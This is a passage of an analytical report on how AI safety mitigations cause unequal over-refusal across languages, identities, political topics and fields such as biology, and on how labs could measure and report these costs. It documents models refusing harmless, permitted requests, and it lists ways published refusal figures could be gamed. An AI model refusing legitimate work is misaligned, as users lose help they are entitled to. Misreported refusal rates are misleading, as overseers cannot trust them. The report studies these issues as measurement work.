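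Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users, so its errors weren't due to a lack of knowledge, which is harder to rule out in a comparison between languages. The cause is still unclear, though. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters may reward a model for not misleading someone who seems unlikely to spot an error. But that training serves many purposes besides safety, and the researchers had no version of Claude without it. They also acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the figures are evidence that such a gap can exist, but they don't show that current models have it.

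Users rarely state their race or schooling, but the way they write may reveal it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identity with dialect by asking models to complete sentences from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics. In some conditions the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same sentence with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". In others the user gave no biography but phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

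Haq and Saldías tested two models, but Qwen3-VL-8B never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma-3-12B. After adjusting for differences between the prompts, they found that Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White. It almost never refused users who wrote in dialect without a biography. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers safety filters and that writing in dialect bypasses them.

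Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation for the second half of this. Each condition had about 2,200 responses, and nearly all the refusals were mild evasions, such as asking to see the full prompt.

| What the model saw | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Says he is Black | 630 (29%) |
| Says he is White or Singaporean | 848 over both conditions (19%) |
| African American English, no biography | 116 (5%) |
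| Standard English, no biography | 95 (4%) |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 16 (1%) |

Refusals drop sharply when the biography is removed, whatever the dialect. African American English drew slightly more evasions than standard English did. Only the Singaporean result suggests that dialect itself reduces refusals.

Safety filters also probably had little to do with these results. Just 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit policy blocks, and the White profile received more of those than any other. A job title followed by half a sentence from an encyclopedia may not make clear what the user wants, so asking for the rest of the prompt is a fair response. None of this explains why the Black profile drew so many more evasions than the other two. That difference is worrying, but it could come from the model's original training data as easily as from a mitigation, and the experiment can't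 separate the two.

### The people a request mentions

More of the research tests requests that mention a group. These tests are easier to run because a researcher can write the group's name into a prompt without knowing anything about users. But they don't show which users the mitigations disadvantage.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* audited 21 models with public weights, in English only. One test used about 125,000 harmless statements about 13 groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of them overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that an answer might seem discriminatory. The gaps between groups are too large to be due to chance, given an average of more than 9,000 statements per group. But they might be due to differences in the statements, since each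 group had its own set and some sets may have covered more sensitive topics.

The audit didn't compare models with and without safety training. Still, a lack of ability before safety training seems an unlikely cause, because a model that can discuss Latinos in English can also discuss Jewish people in English.

Refusal rates for harmless statements vary widely between models. On the same set, Llama-3-8B refused 17%, Llama-3.1-8B 8.6% and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B 2%. If one group's rate were always double the average, the first model would refuse 34% of its members' harmless statements and the last would refuse 4%. Few people would press for change over a 4% refusal rate, even though the ratio is the same.

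Stricter models weren't reliably safer, either. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of answering harmful ones (r = −0.03). On a test of borderline requests, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones. A company could therefore remove some refusals without making its model less safe. These figures compare different models, though, and tightening a single classifier normally does catch more harmful requests.

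The audit's results only partly support its claim that models protect disabled people least. Airavata did worst on hateful prompts about mental disability, giving unsafe answers to 9% of them. But most of the other models had rates close to zero for every group, and DeepSeek-R1-7B did better on mental disability than on any other group.

In the hate speech experiment, Im and colleagues divided each target category's share of the refused texts by its share of all the texts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. At these ratios, a model that refused 10% of all the texts would refuse about 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender and sex. The models also refused texts more often when they were more toxic. The ratios don't adjust for toxicity, so nationality may rank first partly because the texts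 about it were more toxic. These refusals slow down moderators and others who clean up abusive text, who may belong to any group.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used a more tightly controlled design to study a different question, whether models refuse harmful requests more often when they target some groups than others. They adapted 800 requests for harmful material from an existing dataset so that each could be tested with 41 different target groups. Only the group's name changed, so other differences in content couldn't distort the comparison. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or Muslim than when it was American, French or Taoist. In one example, a model declined to produce stereotypes about Mexicans but supplied some about the French. GPT-4o showed no significant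 difference by gender, while the other models refused most often when the target was transgender.

All of these requests should have been refused, so the results measure how evenly a safeguard protects people rather than how much refusals burden them. Here, it protects the French less well than it protects Mexicans. A high refusal rate is bad if the requests are harmless and good if they are harmful, so a table that mixed the two wouldn't show which groups a safeguard serves badly.

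Khorramrouz and Levy also varied one mitigation, an external safety filter that developers can switch on or off in Gemini, and found no significant change in the responses. That suggests the unequal refusals came from the model and not from this filter, although they tested it only at its most lenient setting and switched off.

### Requests to criticise a government

The largest political comparison comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its social networks. In March 2026, the board asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five, including Japan and the United States,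 don't. The models refused 34% of requests about the places that enforce such laws and 14% of requests about the others.

The board sent every request in English from an address in Australia, so the results show how models respond to different subjects, not how they treat users in Thailand. Many people who want a flyer against the Saudi government are presumably Saudi exiles, but the board didn't test that.

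The Oversight Board says it can't tell whether a safety mitigation caused the difference. It had switched off the optional content filters of the cloud services it used, so those can't be responsible. Other possible causes include the training data, the training that shapes a model's behaviour and deliberate restrictions. Some refusals cited local law, in one case Thailand's law against insulting the king. But a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. Several models produced replies stating that they never criticise named leaders, then wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles.

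Taiwan doesn't fit well with the idea that models absorb repressive laws. It strongly protects speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above every other permissive one. Perhaps models treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive, but with only ten places in the sample, other explanations are possible.

The gap also depends on the kind of request, so testing only some kinds can miss it. When the board asked for opinions about the same governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both sets of places. When it asked for material that justified or joked about violence, they refused 94% of the time for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones.

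Some of the refusals are defensible. A flyer that insults the Thai king could put the person who hands it out in prison, and a model can't distinguish a user in Bangkok from one in Melbourne. But a warning would serve the user in Bangkok about as well as a refusal, without denying the flyer to the user in Melbourne.

### Fields of work

The largest measured differences are between fields. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several outside organisations ran their usual tests on it and found that its classifiers kept interrupting the tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their results.

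Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable 5 in two ways. In one, the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request the safeguards blocked. In the other, every blocked request counted as a failure.

| Test | With fallback answers | Blocked requests count as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
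| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

The blocks barely affect Fable 5's result on the overall index, but they took it from second place to 94th on the science questions. The safeguards would therefore have little effect on a company's staff unless it employed scientists, and a company that looked only at the index would miss that exception.

Both scores come from the same run, and Fable 5 never got to answer the blocked questions, so the difference reflects the blocks rather than a weakness in science. The comparison doesn't show how much each classifier or the model's own refusals contributed.

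The scores also show how much fallback helps. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered at least 37.6% of the science questions after they were blocked, or the first score couldn't be so high. Even if Fable 5 would have got every question right, the loss with fallback was at most 6.8 points on this test, the gap between 93.18% and 100%. Without fallback, the loss was at least 37.6 points. The apps had fallback by default and the API did not, so a chemist who used Claude's app and one who used software built on the API could have had the same questions flagged and formed very different opinions of the product.

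Vals AI reported that nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. If everyday requests were refused at the same rate, a biologist who devoted half of her requests to biology would have had about half of all her requests blocked, while a tax lawyer would have had almost none blocked. But these were exam questions, and the classifiers may have blocked them more often than everyday requests. Nobody outside Anthropic could check this, because that would require a sample of biologists' actual requests.

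Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, saw less interference on a broader mix of work. Its index combines ten tests, and Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly on science questions. Anthropic gave a figure of under 5% at launch, but it counted sessions of ordinary use rather than test tasks, so the two figures don't conflict.

Long tasks fared worse. On Agents' Last Exam, which gives models long tasks with checkable results, the safeguards intervened on about 35% of the tasks, sometimes halfway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. The 5.2-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much fallback reduced performance, because the two figures come from different tasks. If the diverted tasks were easier than the rest, the true reduction was larger, and if they were harder, it was smaller.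 Measuring it would require running the diverted tasks on Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, but outside testers had no access to that model.

All of these results are for the classifiers at launch. Anthropic has since retrained several of them, so a biologist who uses Fable 5.2 should have much less trouble. The tests still show how unequally one company's mitigations have burdened different groups of users in practice, on a leading commercial model. This kind of inequality is also the easiest to defend, because Anthropic meant to block more biology than tax law, since biology can be used to kill more people. No company has a similar safety reason to refuse more harmless questions in Vietnamese than in English.

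### Reasoning scores

Safety training may also make models worse at reasoning, even on problems unrelated to safety. Tiansheng Huang and other researchers called this loss the "safety tax" in 2025. Reports of it usually give one score for each test, so they rarely show whether some groups of users lose more than others.

Yoon and colleagues report some results by language for their models, with and without safety training, on ordinary multilingual tests that included logic and general knowledge. The released models mostly scored higher than the copies with safety training removed. But removing the training had also damaged the copies, so these scores can't show whether the training itself had lowered reasoning ability.

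These figures are more useful for comparing languages. The difference between the two versions was nearly the same in every language, varying from the English figure by an average of only 0.6 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5, the penalty on sensitive questions was 12.9 points larger for Arabic speakers than for English speakers, while on the ordinary tests the two languages were about two points apart. A company that used only the ordinary tests would have missed most of this gap.

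## Whether a lab can measure the cost of each mitigation for each group

Outside researchers can rarely switch a company's mitigations on and off, so few published comparisons show what caused a gap between groups. A lab has much more to work with, including real conversations, its classifiers' scores and unreleased versions of its models. Measurement is still difficult because mitigations overlap, models rarely refuse harmless requests, the lab doesn't know who most of its users are, and test prompts and graders may be less reliable for some groups than for others.

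### Separating overlapping mitigations

Suppose users send 1,000 harmless requests to a system with two filters, A and B. Each filter would block 30 requests on its own, including 20 that both would block, so together they block 40. B's share of the 40 depends on how the lab counts the 20 that both would block.

| Method | Blocks due to A | Blocks due to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each filter alone | 30 | 30 | 60 |
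| Remove each filter from the full system | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Credit whichever filter fires first (A runs before B) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Average over both possible orders | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Running each filter alone counts the 20 shared blocks twice, and removing one filter at a time leaves them out. Averaging the blocks each filter adds over every order of adding the filters gives its Shapley value, and these values always add up to the right total. But to calculate them, the lab has to test every combination of mitigations, 32 for five mitigations and 1,024 for ten. Removing five mitigations one at a time takes only six tests, one for the full system and one for each removal.

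The removal figure is the most useful one for a decision about filter B because it shows how many requests users would get back. But it leaves out requests that both filters block. If both filters blocked the same 30 requests in Hindi, removing either one would free none of them, and a card with only removal figures would suggest that neither filter affected Hindi speakers. A lab that publishes these figures should therefore print each group's rate for the full system next to them.

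The easiest method uses responses that the lab has already stored. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that when a filter blocks a request, it replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. A lab can count the filter's blocks by searching for that exact message, then use a grader to count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. This method attributes each refusal to the layer that acted first, so it can't show whether the model would have refused the blocked requests anyway. To measure what the filter changed, the lab still needs a run without the filter.

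Real safeguards also interact. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) applied seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and sent it 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. They counted a prompt as refused if it got no answer, whatever the reason.

| Setup | Harmless prompts refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 8 |
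| Prompts refused in at least one of seven single-safeguard tests | 60 |
| Expected total if the seven refused independently | 81 |
| All seven safeguards together | 83 |

The gap between 60 and 81 exists because the safeguards refused many of the same prompts. But the combined system refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. One safeguard adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse, and another sends it several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. Together they changed the model's input, and it refused more prompts.

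For one of the seven, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, the measured cost depends heavily on the method. Adding it to the bare model raised refusals by 18 points, from 8 to 26, while removing it from the full set lowered them by 1 point, from 83 to 82. Both figures correctly measure its cost. A commercial system refuses far less than this one did, so these effects won't be the same size there, but the same ambiguity will arise wherever safeguards overlap.

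Overlap can also differ between kinds of work. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue access level gives security professionals less screening. OpenAI found that it raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. With the same access, Astra still completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced security requests. So a lab that measures a mitigation's effect on one group can't assume that the effect is the same for another.

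### Why classifiers are easier to test than refusal training

A lab can measure how often a classifier would block users' requests by running it in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but blocks nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new Anthropic system for detecting weapons-related requests flagged 0.05% of production traffic in shadow mode, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share of harmless traffic flagged may have been lower.

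Measuring the effect of a different threshold takes even less compute. If the lab stores each request's score, it can work out what any threshold would have blocked without running the classifier again. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's engineers did something close to this for the older system. They tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. They must have calculated the overall false-positive rate for many settings. If they also had each request's language, they could have used the same scores to calculate that rate for each language.

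Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) already reports separate false positive rates for short prompts that tend to set off a detector needlessly, harmless prompts that are especially hard to tell from harmful ones, and random long conversations. These categories describe traffic rather than groups of people, but adding a language label would take little extra work.

Shadow mode doesn't show what happens after a block. A user might rephrase the question, give up, or spend the next hour on a weaker fallback model. Output classifiers add a smaller complication. They score the model's answers, so the lab has to generate new answers whenever it changes the model or its system prompt.

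Refusal training usually has no threshold to adjust, so the lab needs a second model for comparison, identical except for that training. Researchers with access to the weights can make a rough substitute. Yoon and colleagues used copies whose makers had found a pattern of internal activity that was associated with refusing, then altered the weights to remove it.

Labs already have some of the model versions they would need. Anthropic mentions a "helpful-only" version of Claude Fable 5.1 that has no safeguards, and says outside evaluators may test the model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. Comparing the versions with and without that training would measure the cost of all the harmlessness training together. To find out how much of that cost came from, say, the biology examples, Anthropic would have to train another version without them. That would be expensive for a frontier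 model, so a lab might try it on a small model first, though the result might not hold for the large one.

OpenAI has found a partial way around this. It can switch on Astra's stricter refusal boundary in high-risk cases, so the same weights can run at two levels of strictness. If OpenAI sent the same harmless prompts through both, it could compare how often the model itself refuses them at each level. It still couldn't measure the cost of the ordinary boundary, because that training is present in both settings.

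### How many prompts each group needs

Anthropic's over-refusal rate of 0.34% for Fable 5.1 is typical of the difficulty. When refusals are this rare, a lab needs a great many prompts to tell whether two groups differ. The usual formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *n* is the number of prompts per group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups are really the same (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 0.3% and 0.6%, *n* is about 7,800.

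| Rates to tell apart | Harmless prompts per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3% and 0.6% | 7,800 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |

Every row shows a doubling of the refusal rate, but detecting it takes 18 times as many prompts for the rarest refusals as for the most common. The gaps that burden users most are also the easiest to detect. For example, a lab could show with a few hundred prompts that a classifier blocks life scientists much more often than accountants.

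Small samples can produce false reassurance as well as false alarms. If a model refuses none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true refusal rate could still be almost 0.3%, because at that rate it would get through 1,000 prompts without a refusal about 5% of the time. When there are no refusals, dividing three by the number of prompts gives roughly this upper limit. In a test of the older Anthropic classifiers on 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. That was enough for a pooled estimate, but split among seven languages it would leave an average of fewer than three per language.

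Anthropic's newer test seems to be much larger. If the ±0.06 points around its 0.34% is an ordinary 95% margin of error, the company graded roughly 36,000 responses. An equal split would give about 5,200 per language, enough to tell a rate of 0.3% from one of about 0.7%. So Anthropic could probably publish a useful figure for each of the test's seven languages now. It couldn't do the same for each of the 112 combinations of language and policy area, which would have only about 320 responses each. Even if none of those 320 were refusals, the true refusal rate could still be 0.9%.

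All these calculations assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence, which often isn't true. If a lab makes ten versions of each question, the model will tend to refuse all ten or none. With a correlation of 0.3 between versions, 7,800 such prompts carry about as much information as 2,100 unrelated ones. Real traffic has the same problem when one programmer sends 500 requests about the same project.

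A lab can test fewer requests if it samples only those that could be blocked. In one version of Anthropic's two-stage system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier, and only those requests could be blocked there. Suppose such a system blocks 0.05% of one group's harmless requests and 0.1% of another's. Detecting that difference would take about 47,000 randomly chosen requests per group. If 10% of each group's requests reach the second stage, the block rates among those requests are 0.5% and 1%, and about 4,700 of them per group would be enough. The lab would also have to count how often each group's requests reach the second stage, which it should be able to do from its logs.

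### Too many comparisons

A table of all 112 combinations, each tested at the 5% level, would also contain five or six false alarms on average (112 × 0.05 = 5.6). The chance of at least one is over 99%, assuming the tests are independent.

The lab could correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 112 tests, this raises the required sample from 7,800 to about 19,000 prompts in each combination, or over two million in all. Methods that limit the share of false alarms among the reported differences require fewer prompts, but the 320 that most combinations have would still be too few.

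A lab needs fewer prompts if it tests fewer comparisons. If it chooses four comparisons before seeing any results, it needs about 11,100 prompts per group, even with Bonferroni's correction. Every published rate also needs a confidence interval, so that readers can tell "no refusals in 300 prompts" from "no refusals in 30,000".

Statistical models that share information between groups can improve estimates for small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. A separate estimate from six people is close to useless, so the paper's method also uses data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80.

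For refusals, the model would estimate the rate for drug questions in Hindi as

overall rate + adjustment for Hindi + adjustment for drugs + adjustment for that combination

and apply a penalty that shrinks an adjustment towards zero unless the data support it. In the diabetes data, this made estimates for small groups much more accurate and narrowed the intervals by up to 20%. Getting the same improvement from a larger sample would take about 56% more data.

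If a faulty classifier rule blocks drug questions only in Hindi, the method's penalty will pull the estimate for Hindi drug questions towards the normal rates around it and make the fault look smaller. Most of the outcomes that Herlihy and colleagues studied were also far more common than refusals that occur 0.3% of the time. Even with their method, some intervals were so wide that they called the results inconclusive and warned against reading them as evidence that the groups were equal. A system card should not treat inconclusive results as evidence of equality either.

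### Identifying the groups

Companies can see a request's language, subject and product, but usually not the user's ethnicity, education or disabilities. They know even less about people who use another firm's app, because that firm sends the requests.

A lab can guess a trait from other signals, as OpenAI does when it predicts that a user is under 18. It could guess ethnicity from names and dialect in the same way, but wrong guesses make real differences look smaller. Suppose a classifier blocks 2% of one group's harmless requests and 1% of everyone else's. If 70% of the people the lab places in the group belong there, and so do 5% of the people it places outside, the measured rates will be 1.7% and 1.05%. The measured gap is about a third smaller than the real one, so the lab needs more than twice as many prompts to detect it. People who write to a chatbot in dialect may also differ in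 other ways from those who switch to the standard form, so results based on dialect might not apply to the whole group.

A lab can test whether a system reacts to a user's name by sending the same request under different names, as OpenAI did in its study of stereotypes. This avoids guessing about real people, but it can't show whether a group loses more because of what its members ask about, since the requests are the same for every name.

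Voluntary panels would fill some of that gap. A lab could invite users to state their ethnicity, education or disabilities and let it count their blocked requests. If 1,000 people from one group sent 100 requests each, and 2% of those requests touched on sensitive subjects, the lab would have 2,000 relevant requests. With a second panel of the same size for another group, that is nearly enough to tell a 1% block rate from a 2% one. Volunteers may not be typical, though. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness they have hidden from their family is unlikely to join.

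European law allows a panel if its members explicitly consent to the use of their sensitive data. Without consent, Article 4a of the AI Act allows a lab to use such data only if other data wouldn't be enough, so the lab would have to consider the name test before labelling real users by ethnicity.

When a conversation's text indicates which group the user belongs to, a language model can read it in place of staff, as one did in Anthropic's analysis of vulnerability searches. Anthropic could count blocks by language or apparent profession in the same way. But privacy methods commonly suppress totals that come from only a few people, so they often omit the same groups that a pooled figure hides. Some business customers also have agreements that the AI company will keep none of their data. If hospitals were more likely than other customers to have such agreements, a sample of stored conversations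 would underrepresent clinicians.

### Choosing prompts and checking the graders

The same classifier can block few harmless prompts in one set and many in another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their detectors to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. Adding that detector raised refusals from 8 to 26 on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A company that quoted only the 1% would be accurate about ordinary instructions, but a toxicologist would still have her work interrupted often.

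Comparisons between languages need particular care because users of each language may ask about different subjects. Yoon and colleagues kept the subjects the same by translating their prompts. In real use, if Thai speakers ask about medicines more often than English speakers do, they may meet more refusals even when the model treats each question the same in both languages. A lab can separate the effect of subject from the effect of language by reporting one refusal rate for real traffic and another for samples with the same mix of subjects in every language.

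Automated graders may also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. When refusals are rare, even a small difference in error rates can distort the comparison. Suppose a model refuses 0.3% of harmless prompts in both English and Korean, and the grader spots all of these refusals. If the grader also mistakes 0.1% of normal English answers and 0.5% of normal Korean ones for refusals, the measured rates will be about 0.4% and 0.8%. The grader's errors alone would make it seem that the model refuses Korean speakers twice as often.

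Yoon and colleagues found that their grader agreed with native speakers about equally well in English, Korean and Chinese. But they didn't check it in Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese. They also tested it on choosing the more helpful of two answers, which is a different task from spotting a rare refusal.

A lab can check most of the results that matter. At a 0.3% refusal rate, 7,800 prompts produce about 23 refusals, and a native speaker could read all of them in an hour or two. They should also read a sample of the other answers, in case the grader missed any refusals. Classifier blocks don't need this check, because the system records them.

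Deciding which requests are harmless is more difficult, because experts can disagree even when they apply the same rule. Suppose two biologists review 1,000 prompts. They agree that 900 are harmless, and the classifier blocks 9 of those. They disagree about the other 100, and the classifier blocks 30 of them. The refusal rate for harmless prompts is 1% if the lab counts only the agreed prompts as harmless and 3.9% if it counts all 1,000. Publishing both rates would show readers how much the result depends on the disputed prompts.

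Comparing different tests of the same model can also mislead readers. OpenAI measured how often its models avoided over-refusing harmless biology prompts, without the surrounding safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.9% and Astra 97.8%, so over-refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. In a separate test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, Astra with safeguards on allowed 95.3% of harmless requests and stopped 4.7%. The 2.5-point difference between Astra's two results can't be attributed to the classifiers, because the tests used different prompts and graders. OpenAI could get a valid figure by running one set of prompts with and without the safeguards.

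### A minimal design and its cost

Companies often get stuck before they reach any of these calculations. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), a study based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, defined a fairness problem as any undesirable difference in how a system performs for different groups, which would include unequal refusals. In the 26 interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), one participant said that fairness "took different meanings" across the team, and another that the organisation had no consistent evaluation systems. Others mentioned limited data and models too opaque to assess. These people worked on many kinds of AI, so the interviews don't show how common the problems are at frontier labs, but they suggest that a company would get further with a short, fixed test than with an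 instruction to look for unfairness.

One such test could cover the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, because their costs are large and a lab can measure them without training a new model. The lab would test each classifier at two thresholds, the one in use and a looser one chosen beforehand. It would compare six groups of users, three defined by language (English, Hindi and Arabic) and three by kind of work (clinical medicine, laboratory biology and defensive security). The lab would report 24 refusal costs, and would measure coverage at each threshold with the harmful prompts it already uses.

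The language groups need the most requests because differences between them may be small. Comparing Hindi and Arabic with English for each classifier makes four tests, so each language needs about 11,100 harmless requests. These need to come from real traffic on subjects close to those the classifiers screen, with the same mix of subjects in each language. For the work groups, 2,000 requests each would be enough to estimate every rate to within about 2.2 percentage points. The total is 39,300 requests.

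The lab would run both classifiers in shadow mode and let the full model answer every request. That single run would let it calculate the cost of each classifier alone and of both together, at both thresholds. To measure the capability cost, the lab would also generate answers to the flagged requests with the fallback model and have a grader compare them with the full model's answers.

*Behold Mythos!* lists Claude Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The estimate below uses those prices and assumes 500 tokens for each request and 1,000 for each answer. It also assumes that the classifiers flag about 3,000 requests and that two experts, each paid $100 an hour, each spend three minutes on every flagged request and on each of 3,000 others.

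| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the full model | 39,300 | $2,200 |
| Automated grading and fallback answers | 39,300 graded, 3,000 fallback answers | $1,100 |
| Expert review | 6,000 requests, 600 hours | $60,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $63,000** |

Engineers' time would add to this cost, and so would finding reviewers who know both virology and Hindi. After each classifier update, the lab could rescore the same reviewed requests for a small fraction of the original cost, replacing some each time so that the set doesn't become outdated. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed dollar an hour, that would be about three times the cost of this test.

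To measure the system prompt as a third mitigation, the lab would need another run with the prompt removed, which would cost a few thousand dollars in model use plus some extra review. The lab could afford to measure refusal training only if it used a helpful-only version of the model that it already had, and it would get one figure per group for all the refusal training combined.

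## Whether published curves would be gamed or would help attackers

A lab that ran the 24-figure test described above could still publish misleading results, because it would choose the prompts, define what counts as harmless and decide when to measure. Any of these choices can make refusals look less burdensome without helping any user. Accurate figures might help attackers find a safeguard's weak points, or create pressure on labs to loosen a safeguard that prevents disasters.

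### Better figures without better service

Suppose a biology classifier blocks or diverts 6% of harmless requests from life scientists and 1% of everyone else's, and catches 99% of harmful requests. The lab has at least seven ways to make its published figures look better.

| What the lab does | Effect on the published figure | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps half the test prompts for easy ones that never trigger the classifier | Life scientists' cost falls from 6% to 3% | Outsiders choose the prompts |
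| Trains the classifier on the test prompts | 6% falls to 1% on the test but stays at 6% in use | Hidden prompts, replaced regularly |
| Counts 45 fallbacks as answers | 6% falls to 1.5% | A separate count of fallbacks |
| Replaces 40 of the blocks with vague answers | 6% falls to 2% | Graders check for the substance the user asked for |
| Reclassifies 50 of the blocked requests as risky | 6% falls to 1.1% (10 of 950) | Outside graders label the requests before the test |
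| Blocks 6% of everyone else's requests too | The gap between groups falls from five points to zero | Each group's own rate, next to earlier results |
| Loosens the classifier | 6% falls to 1%, while coverage drops from 99% to 95% | Coverage printed beside cost |

Only the last change helps life scientists, and it lets through five times as many harmful requests.

Choosing the prompts is probably the easiest of these to do and to defend. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester's report from June 2026, covers 120 ordinary exam questions. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but 32 of the 45 on high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. By choosing one set or the other, Anthropic could have reported a block rate of 0% or 71% for "academic questions" without inventing any data.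 Even within medicine, the model refused 8.0% of the questions in one test and 99.4% in another, which asked for diagnoses of rare diseases, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026).

Outsiders who choose the test prompts need to include harmless ones that closely resemble dangerous ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the harmless prompts they refused clustered in subjects close to dangerous ones. A test without those subjects would have made both models look far less restrictive.

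A lab can also hide a loss of capability by leaving refused questions out of the average. On a set of medical licensing questions, Okonkwo and colleagues scored Fable 5 at 79.7% when they counted refusals as failures and 96.6% when they left refusals out, and they published both figures. A lab that published only the higher figure would describe the model's medical knowledge accurately but hide how much of it a medical student would get.

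Refusals can be hard to count. Of 305 blocked responses in one of these tests, 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, so a count of empty answers would have missed about an eighth of the blocks. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API, and the system never reported another model's name on any of the 1,945 questions that Fable 5 refused. In Claude's apps, where falling back to another model is the default, a count of outright refusals would have been much lower, and it would have missed the hidden safeguard on AI development.

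A lab needs a stricter grader to detect vague answers. Marshall and colleagues count generic or related information as a refusal if it doesn't contain what the user asked for, and three language models vote on each answer. This method would catch a model that responds to a question about a drug's side effects by recommending a doctor, but it would miss partial answers, which they count as full ones. To measure what users lose from partial answers, a lab needs the comparison of answer quality described in the previous section.

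Reclassification is harder to police because the boundary between harmless and risky requests is unclear. Anthropic says in its published list of cyber uses that it may add items to the prohibited category or remove them. If a lab moved a kind of request from "benign" to "high-risk", blocks on those requests would no longer count as mistakes. The lab could prevent confusion by reporting mistaken blocks under both the old and the new rule for one release.

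Outside graders help, but how they label prompts also determines whose losses are counted. In the BioTIER test, 149 of the 398 prompts a model is meant to refuse are about research methods that could be misused but that the researchers think verified scientists should be able to discuss. Refusing these prompts counts as correct, so the model's score doesn't reflect the help an unverified virologist loses when asking about such a method.

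If a lab made groups more equal by serving the best-served group worse, readers could easily spot it from published absolute rates. In the earlier two-group example, blocking 6% of group A's harmless requests instead of 1% would close the gap with group B, and a reader who saw only the gap would think the product had become fairer. The absolute rates would show that the number of harmless requests blocked had risen from 15,000 per million to 60,000.

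System cards should report coverage alongside cost because either can change without the other. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models only weeks after their first runs.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, May | Harmful prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
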